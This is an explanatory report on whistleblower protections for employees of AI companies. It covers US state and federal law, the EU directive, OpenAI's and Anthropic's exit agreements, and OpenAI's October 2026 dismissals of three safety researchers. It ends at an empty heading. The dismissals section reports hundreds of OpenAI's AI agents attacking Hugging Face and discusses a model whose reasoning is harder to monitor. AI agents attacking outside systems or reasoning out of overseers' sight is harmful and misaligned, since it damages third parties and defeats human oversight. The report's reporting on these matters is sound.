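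Under the New York law, employees are generally expected to tell their employer before going to a public body. Hogan Lovells' *New York dramatically expands whistleblower protection law with sweeping amendments* describes exceptions, including when the employee reasonably believes that a supervisor would destroy evidence, or that the supervisor already knows about the problem and will not correct it. The second exception will often apply in AI safety disputes.

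Illinois kept its employee protections in SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic approved of it. The act copies most of California's employee provisions, including the definition of a covered employee, the anonymous channel and the reporting intervals. Unlike California, Illinois lets a covered employee report directly to the state's emergency management agency as well as to the attorney general.

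As written, the Illinois law provides weaker enforcement than California's. It omits California's rules on attorney's fees, burden of proof and temporary court orders, and creates no private right to sue. Its civil penalties cover failures such as not publishing a framework or not reporting an incident, but not retaliation. An employee will therefore probably have to rely on the state's separate Whistleblower Act. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, SB 315 amends that act to prohibit retaliation for good-faith reports of violations of the new law.

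The Illinois statute also appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts employee reports made "under Section 30" from public records requests, but the employee protections are in section 20, and section 30 covers something else. A court might well read the exemption as the legislature evidently intended, but until one does, employees have some reason to ask how the state will keep their reports confidential.

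The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers do not have to publish and follow a safety framework until January 2028. During the first year, an employee can report a catastrophic danger or a misleading statement about one, but there will be no legally required framework for a developer to breach.

### The federal bill

A national law would spare employees from working out which state's law protects them. The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S. 1792, is a bill with sponsors from both parties. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025 with Senators Coons, Blackburn, Klobuchar, Hawley and Schatz, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions the same day.

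The bill would protect reports about two kinds of problem:

- An **AI security vulnerability** is a security lapse that could allow someone, including a foreign entity, to acquire emerging AI technology by theft or other means.
- An **AI violation** includes a breach of federal law connected with AI. It also includes a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security, as LegisLetter's *S. 1792* explains.

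The bill covers a much broader range of dangers than California's law. It has no threshold for deaths or damage, and employees would not need to hold a particular job to qualify. According to Princeton CITP, it covers current and former employees and independent contractors, who need not prove that anyone broke the law if they act in good faith.

The bill would protect employees who report to people inside the company, regulators, the Justice Department or Congress, according to PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Bill Overview*. The press is not among the protected recipients. An employee who suffers retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay. The company could not enforce a contract that waived these rights, or force the employee into private arbitration first. If a company requires staff to sign arbitration clauses, these limits could matter to employees as much as the money.

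Supporters still see gaps in the bill. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) judge in *AWPA Suggested Amendments* that it already meets most of the requirements for strong legislation, but they propose changes to its scope, penalties, remedies and reporting channels. AIWI warns that the bill might not cover evaluators whom a company contracts to test its models. The bill names independent contractors, so this concern is presumably about people who work for an outside testing firm and have no contract of their own with the developer. AIWI also warns that employees who report violations of state AI law might lack protection. If so, reporting a breach of SB 53 would be protected under the federal bill only if the breach also involved a federal violation, a security vulnerability or a serious danger that the company had failed to address.

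Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* describes a House companion to the Senate bill and a letter of 10 June 2025 in which more than 20 public interest organisations urged Congress to act. PolicySoup's tracker still lists the Senate bill as in committee, with no action since the referral, so employees cannot yet rely on it when deciding whom to tell. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

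### Whether federal law could displace the state rules

Cooley reported in March 2026 that the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws, but that the laws of California and New York would remain in force until Congress or the courts acted. President Trump had issued Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. Davis Polk describes it as a set of directives, including potential lawsuits against states, aimed at "the most onerous and excessive" state AI laws. The order does not repeal any state statute.

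SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it or that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. The contract exception could matter to an employee who works on a government project.

The effect on employees would depend on the wording Congress chose. A law that displaced all state regulation of frontier models could remove both California's safety duties and its special protections for covered employees. Section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 would probably survive such a law because they apply to employers in every industry. But California employees would then have fewer violations to report, since SB 53 created many of the relevant duties. If Congress passed a pre-emption law without S. 1792 or a similar bill, many employees would be in the same legal position as before 2026.

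### The European Union

Article 87 of the European Union's AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act, instead of creating a separate whistleblower law for AI. The directive sets minimum standards that each member state has put into its own law, so courts, procedures and penalties vary by country.

The directive protects employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff, as well as people working for suppliers. They must have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach. An employer that dismisses someone after a protected report must prove that it had other, justified grounds, and a contract cannot waive the employee's rights.

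Like most US law, the directive protects employees only if they report a suspected breach of the law. The AI Act makes such a breach easier to show, because Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as serious risks to public health or safety. Releasing a model despite a dangerous test result could breach that duty. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

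#### When an employee may go public

Article 15 of the directive protects public disclosure on either of two grounds. The first applies when the employee has reported to a public authority, directly or after reporting inside the company, and no appropriate action has followed in time. The authority normally has three months, or up to six in duly justified cases. The company's silence alone does not meet this condition, so an employee who went to a reporter as soon as the company missed its own deadline, as Saunders would allow, would have to rely on the second ground.

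That other ground allows an employee to go public without waiting if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may constitute an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage. The directive also permits immediate disclosure if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success, for instance because someone may destroy evidence or the authority may be colluding with the company.

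An employee could make a good case that a model that helps create biological weapons and goes on sale next week is an imminent danger. The case is much weaker for a possible loss of control over more advanced systems several years from now. Many AI safety concerns fall between these two, and an employee who goes straight to the press risks a court finding that the danger was not imminent.

#### The AI Office's reporting tool

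The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. People can use it to report suspected breaches of the AI Act anonymously and to exchange messages with the office afterwards. Their reports reach regulators who have technical knowledge and the power to demand information from the company.

An employee in California can send a report to the EU's AI Office, but European law may not help if an American employer then dismisses that employee. SB 53's list of recipients includes a federal authority but no foreign one, and it is unclear whether section 1102.5's reference to a government agency would cover the AI Office. Reporting to the AI Office is much safer for an engineer in the company's Paris or Dublin office.

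### One failed test and four recipients

Suppose an engineer runs safety tests for a large frontier developer in California. A new model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon that could kill hundreds of people. The company's published framework requires stronger safeguards before release, but managers schedule the release without them. The engineer, who is not a supervisor, acts alone and sends the test results to a manager, the state attorney general, an outside safety group and a newspaper.

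The table shows whether each law would protect the engineer. For the New York, Illinois and European rows, we assume that the engineer works in that jurisdiction and that "attorney general" means the equivalent local authority.

| Law | Manager | State attorney general | Outside safety group | Newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| California section 1102.5 | Yes, for the suspected violation | Yes, but trade secrets are a risk | No | No |
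| Securities law | Only for suspected fraud, mainly at public companies | No; a report to the SEC could qualify | No | No |
| Federal trade-secret immunity | Not normally needed | Yes, against trade-secret claims only | No | No |
| Dismissal against public policy | Possibly | Possibly | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| National Labor Relations Act | No | No | No | No |
| New York section 740 (the RAISE Act adds nothing) | Yes | Yes, usually after telling the employer | No | No |
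| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| S. 1792, if Congress passes it | Yes | Uncertain | No | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes, through the company's reporting channel | Yes, including the AI Office | Only if Article 15 is met | Only if Article 15 is met |

California law protects the engineer's report to the manager because the engineer tests models and the company is about to break its own framework. If the engineer wrote software for the sales team, SB 53's protection for reporting dangers would probably not apply, but section 1102.5 would still protect a report of the framework violation. If the framework also allowed the release, that engineer would have no clear statutory protection in California, though New York's section 740 could still protect the same report.

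The engineer should be careful about what to send to the attorney general. Unlike section 1102.5, SB 53's employee provisions contain no exclusion for trade secrets, so a covered employee is in a stronger position when the test results themselves are the evidence. The engineer should still identify the broken framework commitment as well as the danger, so that section 1102.5 and the federal trade-secret immunity can apply too.

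The **outside safety group** may know more about biological risks than the attorney general's staff, but US law does not protect reports made to it. The result could change if the company had hired the group to evaluate the model and sharing results with it was part of the engineer's job, because the disclosure might then have been authorized. In Europe, the directive's preamble mentions civil society organisations alongside the media as possible recipients of a public disclosure, so the engineer would have to meet the conditions of Article 15 to be protected.

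SB 53 would not protect an engineer who gave the results to a newspaper reporter, even if the company and the attorney general had both done nothing for a year. EU law would protect an engineer who went public after reporting to an authority and seeing no appropriate action within the time limit. If the release were planned for next week, the engineer might be justified in going public at once. US labour law does not protect an engineer who acts alone over a danger to the public.

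The engineer's position is harder to assess if all four messages go out on the same day. The company will probably argue that it dismissed the engineer for the leak to the newspaper, not for the protected reports to the manager and the attorney general. If the engineer shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, SB 53 requires the company to prove that it would have made the same decision over the leak alone. A company that has dismissed other staff for similar leaks might be able to prove this, especially if its records show that the decision-makers were concerned only with the leak. The company cannot make this argument if the engineer reports only to the manager and the attorney general.

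## What confidentiality, non-disparagement and equity agreements can enforce

When no law protects a disclosure, the company's power over the employee depends largely on what the employee has signed. Staff at AI companies usually sign a confidentiality agreement when they join. When they leave, some receive a second contract that includes a promise not to criticise the company. Equity and severance pay give them a financial reason to sign and to stay quiet afterwards.

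### How the contracts work

A **confidentiality agreement** forbids an employee from sharing specified company information, and it usually still applies after the employee leaves. A company has good reason to protect its source code, model weights, training methods and security arrangements. But an agreement that covers everything not yet public also covers a failed safety test. If an employee breaches the agreement, the company can sue for damages or ask a court to order the employee to stop.

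A **non-disparagement agreement** forbids criticism even when the critic reveals nothing secret. Suppose a company publishes a report showing that its model failed a test, and a former employee writes an article calling the model's release reckless. The article breaches no duty of confidentiality, but it could breach a promise not to disparage the company. Some of these agreements are mutual, so the company also promises not to criticise the employee.

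Confidentiality agreements often restrict people with safety concerns more than non-disparagement agreements do. A former OpenAI employee who went on to work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, explained why in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong. Confidentiality already rules out criticism based on what someone saw inside the company, so a non-disparagement agreement further restricts only criticism based on public information. The commenter also mentioned pressures outside any contract, such as a company making life harder for a critic's colleagues.

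Equity is a share in the company, or a right to buy one, and it "vests" when the employee has earned it under an agreed schedule. Staff at a listed company can sell vested shares on the stock market, but staff at a private company usually have to wait for a tender offer, when the company lets current and former staff sell. A private company can therefore pressure former employees by excluding them from these sales, without taking their shares.

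Companies often don't owe departing employees severance, so offering it in return for a promise is an ordinary bargain and much easier to defend than threatening to take back pay they have already earned.

### Reports to authorities and statements to the press

A clause that is unenforceable against an employee who reports to an agency can still bind an employee who talks to a reporter. The table uses the SEC as the agency because SEC Rule 21F-17, which prohibits hindering reports, applies to any individual.

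| Clause | Report to the SEC about a possible securities violation | Interview with a reporter |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing of confidential information | The company may not use it to block the report | Generally binds, even if the information concerns safety |
| No criticism of the company | The company may not use it to block the report | Generally binds, with exceptions for some subjects |
| Company consent needed before disclosing information | Unlawful if it covers reports to the SEC | Generally binds for confidential information |
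| No acceptance of a whistleblower award | Unlawful | Not relevant |
| No mention of the agreement itself | The employee may still show it to the SEC | Generally binds unless the company gives a release |

According to Legal Dive, an employer can break the SEC's whistleblower rule with an agreement that prohibits or discourages contact with regulators, even if it never enforces the agreement. In 2023 the SEC fined the energy company Monolith Resources $225,000 over separation agreements that barred staff from collecting whistleblower awards. It also fined the investment firm D.E. Shaw $10 million for forbidding employees to disclose confidential information to third parties without an exception for SEC whistleblowers.

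California's SB 53 likewise overrides any contract that blocks a report it protects.

The exceptions that allow public criticism mostly concern how a company treats its staff. In California, according to Fortune (2024), a non-disparagement clause cannot stop an employee from speaking about discrimination, harassment or retaliation at work. An employee punished for a safety complaint might be able to describe the punishment in public, but this exception may not cover describing the model. Federal labour law also limits clauses that stop non-supervisors from discussing working conditions.

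Companies sometimes enforce their exit contracts. Meta took a former employee, Sarah Wynn-Williams, to arbitration. In a letter published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), Senator Grassley accused the company of trying to silence her.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI's exit agreement forbade departing employees from ever criticising the company. *Non-Disparagement Canaries* dates the practice to at least 2017 and quotes the main clauses, including a ban on "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. This ban covered more than defamation, which requires a false statement, because a derogatory remark can be true. Anyone who broke the agreement became liable for all damages OpenAI might incur, with no upper limit. Employees also had to keep the terms confidential "now and forever", which made it hard for colleagues to find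 out what they would face on leaving.

The threat to equity came later. In a staff message leaked to Vox, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the provision dated from 2019. A separation letter told departing employees that they had to sign a release of claims (a promise not to sue) within 60 days to keep their vested units, OpenAI's form of equity. The release document also contained the ban on criticism.

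In two cases that Vox reviewed, the deadline for signing the exit papers was seven days, much shorter than 60. When one employee asked for another week to review them, a company representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. A second employee asked for two more weeks and was warned that not signing "could impact your equity". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

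One former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and told him he could not take part in future tender offers. That would have left him with equity worth a lot on paper and no obvious way to turn it into money.

It is doubtful whether a court would have enforced the agreement. Under general contract law, a new promise is usually binding only if the person making it gets something new in return, and the employees received only equity they had already earned. OpenAI could have argued that its equity documents had always required a release of claims, but someone who agrees to sign a release would not normally expect it to include a lifelong ban on criticism. The former employee at METR signed the agreement and later received legal advice that the whole of it was unlikely to be enforceable. Still, employees had a week to decide and millions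 of dollars at stake, so few would have wanted to test that in court.

#### Kokotajlo's refusal and the reporting

Daniel Kokotajlo refused. He wrote on LessWrong on 11 May 2024 that he wanted to remain able to criticise the company, though he was not yet sure what he would want to say. AIWI cites press estimates that he risked about $1.7 million to $2 million in equity. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still limited what he could say.

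Kokotajlo had not signed the exit agreement, so its secrecy clause did not bind him and he could tell people that it existed. Vox published its first article on 17 May. The reporter, Kelsey Piper, later said that OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. *Non-Disparagement Canaries* names three other former employees who were free of the agreement because they had refused it or OpenAI had never offered it to them, although some commentators have claimed that everyone before Kokotajlo had signed.

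#### The apology

Sam Altman apologised on X the next day and promised to leave vested equity alone. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed any back, that the provision should not have been in any document, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Kwon told staff that the team had noticed the problem about a month earlier, which would mean OpenAI knew about the provision weeks before the public did.

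Vox responded on 22 May with company documents that cast doubt on Altman's account. He had signed the incorporation papers of OpenAI's equity holding company on 10 April 2023. Those papers made vested equity conditional on a release and let the company choose who could take part in tender offers. They also let it reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion". Altman's signature makes his claim of ignorance harder to accept, though it does not prove that he had read or remembered these passages.

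*12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) describes a later court declaration by Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher. Markov said that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the exit agreements and how involved he was in them. Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor, when he made the declaration. He also said that much of his savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose money if Musk won. OpenAI did not comment directly on the allegation.

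#### The release and its gaps

According to NBC Los Angeles, OpenAI wrote to former employees on 23 May, repeating that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed exit papers. It also said it was dropping non-disparagement clauses from future exit papers and promised to release former employees from existing clauses, except mutual ones. This went further than Altman's first post, which had dealt with equity and left the bans on criticism in place.

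Several uncertainties remained:

- Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees, not all of them.
- Some emails released the recipient from the ban on criticism but did not mention the duty to keep the agreement secret. One recipient stayed silent about the release until the company's HR department gave permission to discuss it.
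- The agreement allowed changes only in writing signed by both sides, so the METR employee was unsure what legal effect an email from OpenAI had.
- OpenAI told Vox that former staff had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. It did not promise never to exclude a critic from a tender offer.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, and five had publicly reported being released from it. Many of the others may also have been released but not wanted to discuss it. The post therefore invited former staff who were free to speak to say so, which would make the others' silence more informative. It raised particular concern about former employees who had moved into government and outside safety evaluation, where the public might rely on their judgement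 of OpenAI.

Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, thought the post exaggerated one part of the agreement. He read its ban on "interference" as a rule against taking OpenAI's business relationships, not against anything that might harm its business. But the same clause also banned disparagement, and his reading does not remove that ban.

### The complaint to the SEC

OpenAI's changes to its agreements did not settle whether the old ones had been legal. In a letter dated 1 July 2024, lawyers for one or more anonymous whistleblowers told SEC chair Gary Gensler that they had filed a formal complaint. They alleged that the agreements contained no exception for reports to the SEC, required the company's consent before an employee gave confidential information to federal authorities, and made staff give up whistleblower awards.

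The lawyers wanted the SEC to act even though OpenAI was changing its terms. They cited the SEC's first such case, in 2015, in which it sanctioned the engineering company KBR even though KBR had agreed to correct its wording and contact the employees who had signed. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong replied that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

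Grassley (2024) followed up on 1 August by asking Altman for the revised agreements, the number of employees who had sought permission to disclose information to federal authorities since 2023, and details of any SEC investigations of the company. He set a deadline of 15 August.

The complaint has no known outcome. The SEC told Legal Dive that it does not comment on whether a whistleblower submission exists, and AIWI has found no public record of direct action. The SEC may have closed the matter, decided not to act or never opened an investigation. Even a fine as large as D.E. Shaw's would have been about one eight-thousandth of OpenAI's roughly $80 billion valuation at the time, and the press coverage had already forced a bigger change than such a fine was likely to.

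### What a departing employee risks

An invented example shows how much depends on the type of contract. The assumptions are:

- The company granted the employee 40,000 units, which vest evenly over four years.
- The employee resigns after two and a half years, with 25,000 units vested and 15,000 unvested.
- Each unit is worth $80, the price at the last tender offer, and the price does not change.
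- The employee's family has $350,000 in other assets.
- We ignore tax, legal fees and future salary.

The vested units are worth $2 million and the unvested units $1.2 million. Under an ordinary equity plan, an employee who resigns loses the unvested $1.2 million whether or not they sign anything. The vested $2 million is 85 percent of the family's $2.35 million, the same share that Kokotajlo reported.

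The table compares the cost of refusing to sign under three different contracts. For the second, we assume a 50 percent chance that the employee can sell the units at the same price in five years, and otherwise can never sell them. With a discount of 10 percent a year for the wait, the units are worth about $620,000 today.

| What the company does if the employee refuses | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|
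| Withholds a severance payment of $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Excludes the employee from tender offers | About $1.38 million |
| Cancels the vested units | $2 million |

The threat to cancel vested units can lead an employee to sign even if they think the company probably would not carry it out. With a 10 percent chance of cancellation, the expected loss is $200,000, twice the severance payment in the first row of the table. The table leaves out the risk that, under a contract like OpenAI's, an employee who signed and later criticised the company could face a claim for unlimited damages.

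If an employee speaks out while still in the job and the company dismisses them after the same two and a half years, they normally lose the unvested $1.2 million. Under papers like those Altman signed in 2023, the company could also cancel the vested $2 million, for a total loss of $3.2 million. Anyone considering a public disclosure therefore has good reason to read the equity plan as well as the confidentiality agreement.

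### Anthropic's change of terms

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong in July 2024 that the company had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. Anthropic had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June, about two weeks after Vox's first article, because their routine use conflicted with its mission.

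McCandlish said that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement with Anthropic could now say so, and that the company would not enforce old agreements against people who raised safety concerns. He said he regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether signatories could disclose them. A critic on the forum objected that the agreements he knew of were clear, because they expressly forbade mentioning the clause. McCandlish then added that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement. Like OpenAI, it would continue to honour its own obligations under mutual agreements.

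Anthropic's employees risked much less money than OpenAI's, but at both companies secrecy meant that outsiders could not tell whether a former employee had no complaints or had promised not to voice them.

### The case for strict secrecy

Recent criminal cases have added to AI companies' already strong reasons for keeping their technology secret. The Indian Express reports that in January 2026 a federal jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential AI information on behalf of China. On 13 October the US Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. He has not been convicted. According to a court filing, he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture.

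In July, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and reached some of the company's internal systems, including a large shared store of code. A company exposed to break-ins like this cannot let each employee decide which technical details are safe to publish.

These dangers justify confidentiality about technology but do little to justify a ban on criticism, since such a ban matters mainly when the critic uses public information. An employment contract is also unlikely to deter a spy who already risks criminal punishment for stealing trade secrets.

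Broad confidentiality can conceal security failures. Five people familiar with OpenAI said staff had warned, in some cases before late 2022, that foreign governments could obtain sensitive information fairly easily because the company's controls were so lax. After meetings with leaders, some employees believed management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and had responded decisively to the risks it found. The public learned of the warnings because insiders talked, possibly in breach of their contracts. Their account may also have helped attackers find weaknesses, although OpenAI says it has since restricted access to sensitive work.

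Strict contracts also make it harder to judge the people who do speak. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found few specific allegations in the coverage of the 2024 open letter on the right to warn, and noted that the signatories' agreements might explain this. When a warning is vague, readers can't tell whether the person has weak evidence or has strong evidence they aren't allowed to share.

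A narrower contract could protect the technology and still let employees disclose some safety information. It could list what they must keep secret, such as code, weights and training methods, and permit them to say that the company had broken a published safety commitment. The former employee at METR supported another idea, in which a company marks certain public promises and lets staff attach anonymous public caveats to them. If the company had promised to pause at a certain level of capability, a caveat could warn that it had not paused, without explaining how the model works. Test results would remain a difficult case, because the same figures can prove a danger and reveal what a model can do.

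Senator Chuck Grassley's federal bill would leave most company secrecy in place. His office quotes him as saying that the bill is not about "ending companies’ rights to confidentiality".

### Terms in 2025 and 2026

The main AI companies differ widely in what they have said publicly about their agreements. AIWI reports scores from the January 2026 AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. One category covers whether a company has stated that its confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety.

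| Company | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10 |
| OpenAI | 7 |
| Google | 7 |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba | 0 |

A company that scores zero has disclosed no such protection, but its contracts may still allow safety reports. Even at a company that scores ten, staff might be barred from giving internal documents to a newspaper.

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. The policy recognises employees' right to report to government agencies such as the SEC and prohibits retaliation. AIWI warns that this prohibition may be voluntary and not legally binding, in which case an employee could not sue OpenAI merely for breaking it.

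Anthropic has published a policy for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its commitments on catastrophic risk. AIWI notes that separate policies, which Anthropic had not made public, cover other misconduct. An employee worried about a danger outside the scaling policy would need to read those policies and their own contract to know what they could safely say.

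## Investigating a suspected leak: OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI investigated a suspected breach of its confidentiality rules by employees. On 1 October, it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three deny leaking confidential information, and OpenAI has published no evidence that they did.

Much of what the public knows about the inquiry comes from a Wall Street Journal reconstruction, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. It draws on the researchers' accounts and an OpenAI spokeswoman's answers.

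### What OpenAI was trying to protect

The suspected leak concerned the internal design of OpenAI's models. Since late 2024 the company has released reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. People can read this text, called the chain of thought, to check what a model is doing. OpenAI's staff used it to investigate how hundreds of the company's AI agents attacked the software company Hugging Face in July 2026. A model that did more of its reasoning internally might be more capable but would be harder to monitor.

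OpenAI had a commercial reason to keep such a design secret, because competitors could copy it. The researchers wanted companies across the industry to commit to giving up such designs, since a company that gave up a more capable design alone would fall behind. They therefore had a safety reason to discuss these designs with people at other companies. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper that argued for keeping the chain of thought readable. Wang was a co-author, as were leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

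### From the article to the dismissals

In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for AI companies to avoid opaque designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

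Korbak was in contact with Greenblatt about a different matter. OpenAI had agreed to let the evaluation organisation METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, and had made Korbak the technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse the logs. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", but also warned against an industry race towards models that nobody can monitor. OpenAI released Astra two days later. In an opinion piece, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two other critics of OpenAI note that OpenAI's own paper describes Astra as harder to monitor (Koch,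 2026). Once OpenAI had itself disclosed the effect on safety, the secret worth protecting was how the design worked.

The researchers were speaking openly about risk during these weeks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* quotes a 10 September post in which Balesni put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10 percent. On 11 September, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

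Later in September, within weeks of the article, an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating a leak. Its global security investigations team called in several employees, including the three. About a week before the dismissals, investigators asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says they named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see Balesni's Signal chats with him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set messages in their chats with Greenblatt to disappear automatically. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information and says he never shares such information with reporters.

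On 1 October, OpenAI called the three to separate 2 p.m. meetings and dismissed them. Korbak says a security guard took his badge and walked him out. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals the same day, and the three say they were not its source. OpenAI's first statement, which did not name them, said an investigation had confirmed that three people had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

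On **7 October**, an unnamed research leader sent OpenAI's staff a memo about a letter that the three had written to the company's safety bodies. The leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations and added, as KJZZ reported, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

On 8 October, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni published their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied being the source of The Information's article, which they said had damaged their own work on an agreement between companies. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers keep talking to outside safety organisations.

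On 9 October, OpenAI published a note from its research leaders, which appears in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The leaders said the inquiry had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what’s outlined in the letter". They did not describe the breach, because the company generally keeps employment matters private and did not think a public exchange would settle anything. They added that OpenAI would remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith, which implies that they did not consider the researchers' conduct such a mistake.

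### The two accounts compared

| Disputed point | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account | What neither side has published |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they shared | Sensitive information; investigators suspected details of model designs | Nothing confidential; Balesni removed sensitive details from what he sent | The messages and documents |
| Who received it | An outside evaluator was involved, but the misconduct went further | METR and Greenblatt, as part of their work; never The Information | A list of recipients, or the source of the article |
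| Whether they had permission | They acted outside established procedures, and OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal | METR was Korbak's assignment; Balesni had permission to talk to Greenblatt and consulted his managers | The permissions and their limits |
| Which rule they broke | "Clear policies" on sensitive information | Staff were still developing policies for the METR investigation; OpenAI gave no written explanation | The text of the policies |
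| Wang's access to an executive's email | The access itself was not the problem | She opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes | The access logs and her requests to remove the access |

The researchers say they leaked nothing, and OpenAI says they broke a rule. Both could be true if the researchers sent only harmless messages through Signal but the company had not approved the app. Korbak recalls hearing that he had broken trust by dealing with a third party "through unsanctioned channels". But the spokeswoman said that the use of Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals, and OpenAI has not named the others.

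OpenAI's public comments also leave METR's role unclear. On 1 October, according to The Straits Times, the company said the violations included work with an external organisation that evaluates AI models. It later told NPR that the mishandling went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluator, which suggests this work was part of the case. Yet according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI alleged "a pattern of misconduct" without linking the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. Korbak says the only reason he heard for his dismissal was the way he communicated with METR. METR declined to comment.

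The word "pattern" is ambiguous too. OpenAI says the three violated policies more than once, which could mean that each did so repeatedly or that the company added up separate violations by three people. Repeated violations by one employee after a warning would be much more serious than one violation each.

Wang's case appears to have little to do with the suspected leak. She had access to an executive's inbox because she helped with recruiting, and she says she asked the IT department to remove that access nearly a year earlier. The department did not, and her phone mixed the executive's messages with her own. In September she opened a sensitive email, told the executive and asked IT again to remove the access. She says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing the inbox. If the access was not the problem, as the spokeswoman said, OpenAI must have objected to something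 Wang did with it, but the company has not said what.

The researchers believe OpenAI dismissed them for their safety work. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he had warned for months that the company was losing its ability to monitor what its agents think, and that he believed this was why it had fired him. Balesni wrote that he believed the company had put its near-term corporate interests ahead of safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). After the Wall Street Journal published its reconstruction, Balesni wrote that part of him wished the only cause had been a badly run investigation, "mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

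The simplest version of the researchers' explanation is hard to square with the number of critics at OpenAI. The three say that 394 employees signed the July petition for a slower pace of AI development, and OpenAI evidently did not dismiss them all. But the three were more influential than most signatories. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for such a slowdown, and the other two were pressing for limits on model designs and had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI may have been less willing to tolerate criticism from people who could affect its plans.

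### Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024

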